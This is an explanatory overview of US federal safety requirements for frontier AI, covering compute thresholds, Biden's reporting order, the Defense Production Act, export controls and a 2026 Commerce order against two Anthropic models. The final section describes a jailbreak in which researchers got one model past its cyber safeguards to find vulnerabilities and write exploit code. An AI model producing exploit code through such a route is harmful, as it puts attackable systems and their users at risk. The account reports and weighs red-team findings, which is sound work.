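# US federal safety requirements for frontier AI: what they contain and how long they last

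## How the federal government can impose safety requirements on AI developers

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. As of early December 2026, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary schemes. Tam names two in *United States*, an overview for the law firm Baker McKenzie. One is a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that six AI companies signed in September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Older laws on exports, defense production and government purchasing also apply to AI companies, though Congress wrote them for other purposes.

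Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier models by early December: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and on December 2 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

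### What counts as a frontier model

"Most capable of its time" describes these models reasonably well, but it is a poor legal test because a company needs to know whether a law covers it before it finishes the model. Most drafters therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in July 2026, applies that threshold to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

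A standard approximation gives a sense of the size involved:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model.

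A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, because 10^26 divided by 6 × 10^12 is about 1.7 × 10^13. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, only those active parameters go into the formula. The formula covers only the main training run, but the FRONTIER Act text also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer near the threshold has to add those separately.

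The case for compute is that it is easy to measure and developers can estimate it in advance. It also tracks capability to some degree. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and its performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the approach simple and clean, "albeit imprecise". The imprecision is serious because compute is a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and argues against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly.

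A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the training compute of that year's frontier models at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The US threshold of 10^26 was therefore above every existing model, while the European Union's threshold of 10^25 covered the leading ones. As training runs grow, the US threshold covers more models, including some no longer near the frontier. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold.

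One remedy is a moving threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that, for the next three months, would cover any new model at least a tenth as large as the largest one already trained. This would keep the law aimed at the leading developers, but a company planning a long training run could not be sure what the threshold would be when the run finished.

Congress has mostly preferred a fixed numerical threshold with some way to change it. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (bill text, ETO AGORA, 2024) required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years. A 2025 bill let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act text lets a Commerce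 official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which looks like a mistake if efficiency gains turn out to matter more than growth in training runs.

Some instruments determine which models they cover by cost, revenue or capability rather than by the number of computing operations used in training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. The June 2026 executive order on model testing applies to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

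### The agencies

The Commerce Department handles most federal work on frontier AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless another law or a contract requires companies to follow them. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

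Outside the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and helps protect the government's classified systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, including the ban on deceptive business practices.

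The bills differ on which department should hold the strongest powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists one that would give emergency powers to Commerce, another that would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security, and a third that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

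### Five kinds of instrument

| Instrument | Who creates it | Does it bind a private company? | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Yes | Congress, by another statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Yes, within the limits of that statute | The agency, usually by a new rulemaking; Congress, by statute or a disapproval resolution; courts |
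| Executive order | The president | Only where the order draws on a constitutional or statutory power over the company | The current or any later president, by a new order; Congress, if the power came from a statute; courts |
| Directive to one company | An agency, under an existing law | Yes, the company it addresses | The agency, by withdrawing it; Congress, by changing the law; sometimes courts |
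| Voluntary agreement | The company and the White House or an agency | No | Either side, by walking away |

A statute is the hardest kind of requirement to impose or remove, because either step takes an act of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto from President Trump with every member voting, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January has to start again. That deadline applies to the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

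An agency rule lets specialists fill in details that Congress left open. The agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. A proposal is not binding. The reporting rule that followed President Biden's 2023 order on AI was never made final, so it never took effect. To repeal a final rule, the agency generally has to repeat the same steps and justify the change, and a company or advocacy group can challenge the repeal in court. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can reject a recent rule by a simple majority in both houses, with the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

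The export-control statute exempts BIS from the usual notice-and-comment requirement and from most ordinary court review, so it can make and drop rules quickly. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting computing power on restricted chips through data centers abroad.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that such an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. The president can order the Commerce Department to write a testing guide without much difficulty, since the department works for the president. An order that tells AI companies to submit their models for testing needs a law that lets the government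 demand it, because the companies don't work for the president.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947. The Supreme Court struck the order down, holding that Truman had in effect tried to make law and that his role as commander in chief did not give him the power to seize the mills, even in wartime.

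Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in *Youngstown*. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against what Congress wants. An order requiring all frontier developers to test their models, without a statute authorizing it, would probably fall in the uncertain category at best. A president could argue that the order falls within his own powers over national security or foreign affairs, where courts give presidents more room, but *Youngstown* makes that argument a risky basis for controlling domestic industry.

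To impose requirements on AI developers, presidents look for a statute that gives them the authority. The Defense Production Act authorizes them to give priority to defense-related contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. President Trump used it in April 2020 to order that meat and poultry plants be kept running, and President Biden's 2023 order cited it as the basis for its reporting requirements. The June 2026 order avoids the need for such a statute by asking for voluntary cooperation. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans."

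A president can revoke an executive order by issuing another one. Richards gives the example of a notice about union membership that federal contractors had to post. The first President Bush required it in 1992, Clinton dropped it in 1993, the second Bush brought it back in 2001, and Obama dropped it again in 2009. Congress can cancel an order that rests on delegated power, though a president who supports the order can veto the attempt. Congress can also write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia, and a president must then follow the statute's procedure to end them.

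Agencies can also act against one company at a time. BIS can send an exporter a letter saying that a particular product now needs a license for certain destinations or customers, without first taking public comment. The Entity List names firms that others may not supply with controlled goods without a license. Commerce added the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed and six other firms to it on November 23, according to Lau and colleagues. The agency can impose these restrictions quickly and lift them just as quietly as it imposed them. Their reach depends on the underlying law. BIS can use export law to stop a transfer of technology to a foreign country or foreign person, but that law gives it no general authority to decide whether a model is safe enough for American users.

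A voluntary agreement needs no legal authority, so it can cover almost anything the parties will accept. For example, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies in the Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Missing those dates does not in itself break the law. If a company missed them but publicly claimed otherwise, the FTC might have a deception case, but that is narrower than a power to enforce the commitments themselves.

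### The usual components of a safety baseline

The proposals differ in strength, but most draw on the same seven components:

- A safety framework is the developer's written policy on how it finds, measures and limits catastrophic risks, and a law can require the company both to publish it and to follow it.
- Testing looks for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, preferably before release; the SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside companies, while Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations.
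- Security of model weights means protecting a model's trained parameters from theft and tampering, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it without the developer's controls.
- Incident reporting obliges a developer to tell the government within a set time about specified failures, breaches or losses of control, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.
- An independent audit checks whether the developer follows its framework and whether its controls work, and Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to Tam.
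- Whistleblower protection stops an employer from punishing staff who report dangers, and is missing from the FRONTIER Act's July outline, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
- An emergency order suspends or restricts the development, release or use of a particular model, usually after an official finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

A company can adopt the first five requirements by agreement, and several have published safety frameworks without any federal law requiring it. Whistleblower protection and emergency orders are harder to establish by agreement, because employees need rights they can enforce against the company, and an official who halts a model over its developer's objection needs powers that will hold up in court. Existing laws provide some of these rights and powers, but at the federal level only Congress can extend them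 to frontier developers in general.

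## The 2023 Biden order and its unfinished reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it dealt with civil rights, privacy, employment, competition, the government's own use of AI and other matters outside frontier safety. The main demand on frontier developers came from section 4.2, which told the Commerce Secretary to make certain companies report on their models and computing clusters (large groups of linked chips). The leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July, and section 4.2 was meant to make reporting compulsory.

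The order bound only the Commerce Department. Companies had no duty under it until Commerce sent them a demand for information or issued a rule. Commerce sent demands in early 2024 but never finished the rule.

### Who had to report

The order's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

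- helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets
- evading human control through deception

A model still met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. This makes sense because people can often get around safeguards.

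Since a company can't be sure of a model's capabilities before training it, the order directed the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. It also included numerical thresholds to use until the Secretary did so.

| What the company had | Interim threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations of training compute |
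| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in one data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold is a thousandth of the general one. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold designed for chatbots would miss nearly all of them. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

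The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second fits the general model threshold of 10^26 operations fairly well. A cluster running at that speed would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum speed, so in practice it would take about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic then common in training, so a cluster at the threshold would have needed about 100,000 of them. The reporting duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster, including cloud companies that trained no models of their own.

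No existing model reached the general threshold, so the order also covered "ongoing or planned" training, which meant a company would have to report before it had a finished model. But the interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which is hard to apply to a training run that hasn't started.

### What they had to disclose

Cluster owners had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Developers had to provide three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

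- **Training:** their current and planned work on covered models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and cyber protections guarded them.
- **Test results:** how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and what the company had done in response.

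The third item depended on guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until NIST finished it, developers were to report any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. NIST published drafts on managing misuse risks in July 2024 and January 2025 but no final version before Biden left office, so the interim list applied for the rest of his term.

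Section 4.2 only required reporting. It didn't oblige a developer to test for anything in particular, fix what it found or delay a release. A company that protected its model weights poorly could have complied by describing that protection accurately. The government would at least have known about the weakness, and could then have tried to persuade the company to fix it or looked for another law to use.

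### The Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its authority over companies. The Act gives presidents powers over contracts and materials, and also lets them offer financial incentives for production. President Trump invoked that last power for oil production and refining on October 22, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

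The Act also lets the president demand information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The same section lets the government study whether American industry can support the national defense, and BIS has long used it to survey particular industries.

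Biden's order tried to fit AI into this scheme by presenting the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defense and critical infrastructure. The statutory definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the words "in his discretion" also favor the president.

Critics thought the order stretched the Defense Production Act too far. A Mercatus Center policy paper emphasized that Biden was relying on a Cold War law about national defense to require AI testing reports. Critics argued that information collected under the Act must serve its purposes, such as production and supply, and that a commercial chatbot's performance on a biology test has little to do with either. In their view, Biden was using a supply law to start regulating product safety without asking Congress.

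The order was revoked before any court ruled on the question. A single survey of AI companies looks defensible, since the government can reasonably want to know what a strategically important industry has and how well companies protect it. A permanent system of quarterly safety reports would have been harder to defend, especially if officials had begun using the reports to pressure companies over releases.

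The Act also has an expiry date, which Congress has to keep moving. The information power is at 50 U.S.C. 4555, which is not among the provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from expiry. Its recent history is as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Most of the Act's powers expired |
| November 2025 | Congress revived them until January 30, 2026 |
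| December 2025 | Congress extended them to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense act |
| September 2, 2026 | President Trump signed an extension to December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension is one sentence in a stopgap spending bill, section 2004 of H.R. 6500, which the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces. As of early December the power is therefore in force, but only through this stopgap. The information section grants the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue from those words that it can still demand information after a lapse. A company could reply that the sunset clause ends the information section along with the rest, and it isn't obvious who would win.

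The DPA Modernization Act would renew the powers for longer, until September 30, 2031, and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, with support from both parties, though as of mid-August the Congressional Research Service knew of no Senate companion. The bill would put new conditions on the president's power to prioritize contracts but leave the information power mostly unchanged, apart from a ban on using it to obtain sensitive personal data. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, whose remit would include AI. The bill would therefore preserve the power Biden relied on without endorsing or ruling out his use of it.

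### From a survey to a proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. In January 2024, BIS sent companies a survey, which it later described as a pilot. In a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary that October, the White House said companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

The government didn't publish the companies' answers, and the Act requires it to keep such information confidential in most cases. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many companies reported, how good their answers were or whether officials used them. The White House's account is decent evidence that reports arrived, but little evidence of how useful they were, because the White House had an interest in describing the program as a success.

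BIS released a proposal for a permanent system on September 9, 2024, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes. The formal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added the reports to existing regulations on industrial surveys. It would have worked like this:

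1. Every quarter, a company, person or other organization in the United States would check whether it had crossed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. If so, it would notify BIS.
2. BIS would send questions about training, weight security and red-team results. It could also ask about other matters bearing on a model's safety and reliability, or on national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
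3. A company that had reported earlier but had nothing new would confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters.

The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. It raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some systems with slower networks. It also omitted the separate threshold for biological models, which is hard to reconcile with the order's concern about biological weapons.

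BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. Reporting would have cost those companies very little compared with training a frontier model. Under the Act, willfully refusing to provide information can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine alone would hardly deter a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but the prison term might carry more weight with its executives.

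The public could comment until October 11, 2024. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. Their weaknesses matter less for a reporting rule than for a ban or a license, since a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold only has to file reports.

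BIS had 101 days between the close of comments and the inauguration, but it didn't issue a final rule. Revoking Biden's order would not by itself have erased a final rule based on the Defense Production Act, so President Trump's officials would have had to repeal it or ask Congress to reject it. Because the rule was still only a proposal, they could leave it alone.

### The rule for cloud providers

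Sections 4.2(c) to (e) covered foreign use of American cloud services. A foreign group can train a model for cyberattacks on chips rented from an American cloud company, without buying any. The order told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers report such training and verify their customers' identities.

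Until Commerce set its own test, a model counted only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it on a cluster that met the order's size threshold. This reporting duty was therefore narrower than the one for American developers, who had to report if they had either a large enough model or a large enough cluster.

Biden also relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. His message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, tied the new duties to an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity. This law suited the rule better than the Defense Production Act, since the rule concerned foreign customers and a foreign threat. It also allows far heavier penalties, including criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison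 terms of up to 20 years.

Commerce proposed the rule on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. It would have required American cloud providers to run a written program for identifying foreign customers, much as banks do, and to certify it to Commerce each year. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict particular customers or countries.

President Trump first ordered Commerce to propose the identity checks in Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Biden added the reports on AI training and the duties for resellers. His Commerce Department never issued a final rule, although it had almost nine months to do so after the comment period closed.

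### What Trump revoked and what survived

President Trump revoked order 14110 within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. He used Executive Order 14148, which listed Biden actions to rescind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of promoting American AI dominance. Officials also had 180 days to write an AI action plan and 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

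A review was necessary because revoking the order ended the president's instructions but didn't automatically undo everything agencies had produced under them.

| Item | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Section 4.2's instructions on reporting by developers and cluster owners | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| Section 4.2's instructions on foreign use of American cloud services | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
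| BIS reporting rule | Abandoned as a proposal |
| Customer-identification rule for cloud providers | Left as a proposal when Biden's term ended |
| 2021 Trump order on cloud customer identity | Survived, as order 14148 did not revoke it |
| NIST's guides to generative AI risks and secure software development, published in July 2024 | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| AI Safety Institute | Survived, and is now CAISI |
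| October 2024 national security memorandum on AI | Not on the January 20 list, but exposed to the review |
| Defense Production Act's information power | Survived, with the expiry date described above |

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the national security memorandum that Order 14110 had called for. It directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, with limits on some uses, and made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The NSA and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

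Order 14148 did not revoke the memorandum, and order 14179 did not mention it by name. But the memorandum came out of Biden's order, so officials could suspend or rewrite it under the review. Its standing since then is unclear, partly because a president can change a national security directive without publishing the change. Even if it is still formally in force, it is weak evidence of a lasting safety requirement, because its instructions were addressed to agencies and its testing program was voluntary for companies.

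Biden's January 2025 rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights was based on export-control law and did not depend on order 14110.

The Congressional Research Service finds that President Trump's June 2026 order on model testing, number 14409, contains tasks similar to those in Biden's order 14110. Trump's order also treats advanced models as having potential military as well as civilian uses. But it is voluntary, whereas Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to compel reports.

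### The argument over the order

The best argument for section 4.2 was that the government knew too little. Companies knew their own training plans, security problems and test results, while officials often learned about a model when everyone else did. Regular reports would have given officials some warning and helped them decide whether stronger measures were necessary. The burden was small because only a few very large companies would have had to answer questions, and those questions covered matters they should have been tracking anyway.

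President Trump complained that Biden had burdened the industry and was trying to control it. Order 14179 called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the accompanying White House fact sheet said Biden's requirements would stifle innovation. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the revocation as ending an attempt to paralyze the industry.

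This overstates what the reporting duty did. Section 4.2 gave nobody the power to stop a training run or a release, and there's no public evidence that it delayed one. The complaint about social agendas concerned other parts of the order, particularly those on civil rights and equity. Biden put the reporting duty in the same document as policies that Republicans disliked much more, which made it easy for a successor to discard them together.

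Two criticisms are stronger. The first is that reporting could have been a step toward control. Officials who received confidential test results every quarter would have been under pressure to act on bad ones, and companies might have started to seek informal approval before releasing a model. Congress had not authorized that kind of control, though supporters of regulation might welcome it.

The second criticism, from the opposite side, is that a report about a dangerous model does little good if the official who reads it has no power to respond. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department would have learned, for example, that a company had found serious biological capabilities in its model and stored the weights carelessly. Commerce could have asked the company to do better but could not have blocked a release to American users.

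## Export controls on AI models and the Claude Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to block foreigners' access to two new AI models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Biden order had not given the department the power to block access to models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted its order 18 days later.

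Until then, federal export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. In January 2025, BIS wrote one rule that covered models themselves, but it never enforced it.

### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology to protect national security or support foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover almost all goods, software and technology in the United States, though most can go to most countries without a license. BIS requires licenses for certain items on its Commerce Control List, and for other items when the buyer, use or destination raises enough concern.

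The export regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and emailing it abroad counts as an export. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, because they are the information needed to run a model. Published information is generally exempt, so the regulations don't stop a developer from posting its weights online for anyone to download.

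When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, except refugees and some others. A developer might therefore need a license before a Canadian engineer in its US office could work with controlled weights.

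Lawyers call the letters that BIS sends to single companies "is informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send its best AI chips to China, and in October BIS issued a general rule.

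A letter takes effect immediately, and a company that willfully violates it risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million. Individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties and take away a company's right to export.

### The diffusion rule and its control on weights

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

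The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS left out closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could keep covered weights abroad without an individual license if they met physical and computer security standards. Other recipients needed a license, which BIS planned to refuse in most cases.

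These conditions were the closest the federal government had come to a binding security standard for frontier models, but they applied only to copies that left the country. A developer that kept all its weights in the United States faced no new security requirements, even though a foreign spy could steal them there.

The rule also addressed foreign companies that train models on rented American computers. Renting out computing power had not normally counted as an export, because the customer never receives the chips. But a foreign customer who trains a model usually transfers the finished weights abroad. BIS therefore presumed that some of these rentals would lead to an unauthorized export of weights, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

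On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, Commerce issued a press release on the "rescission" and told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. In one version of the release, Commerce wrote that it had announced a rescission, and in another that it had initiated one. The second was more accurate, because BIS had not issued the regulation it needed to repeal the rule.

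A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the matter at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that a blanket policy of not enforcing a rule is itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted its policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring an export case, so a company that relied on the press release still ran some risk.

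BIS had tried once to repeal parts of the framework. It sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came on November 19, in the interim rule on Chinese developers' use of data centers abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this rule removed entry 4E091.

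The diffusion rule therefore remained in the regulations for 18 months after Commerce announced its end, and the weight control never had any practical effect. The rule's replacement focuses on chips. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know it provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, at roughly 15,800 units each.

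Unpublished weights still fall under the general regulations after the repeal, so a developer can't freely send them to a Chinese military user. But no entry on the control list now specifically covers frontier models, and no export rule sets out how developers should protect them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that redirected many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing.

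The main events, all in 2026, were:

- **June 9:** Anthropic released both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- **June 12:** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.
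- **June 14 and 15:** More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the next day, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from Reuters.
- **June 18:** Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority, evidence and criteria.
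- **June 23:** Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government, according to The Next Web (2026).
- **June 26:** Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) put the number of American companies and federal agencies at over 100.
- **June 30:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

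The order therefore lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 came back 22 days after its launch.

Lutnick's letter made the license requirement effective "until further notice" (Bloomberg, carried by News Times, 2026). It would end only when BIS changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to fix whatever was wrong.

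### The jailbreak

Officials acted because they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic first responded on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It understood the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that if officials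 required every developer to withdraw a model over a narrow one, nearly all new releases would stop.

After reviewing Amazon's report in more detail, Anthropic wrote that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. That is a strong rebuttal if correct, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that only reproduces what a weaker, freely available model can do. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is weaker evidence because CAISI had not published that assessment.

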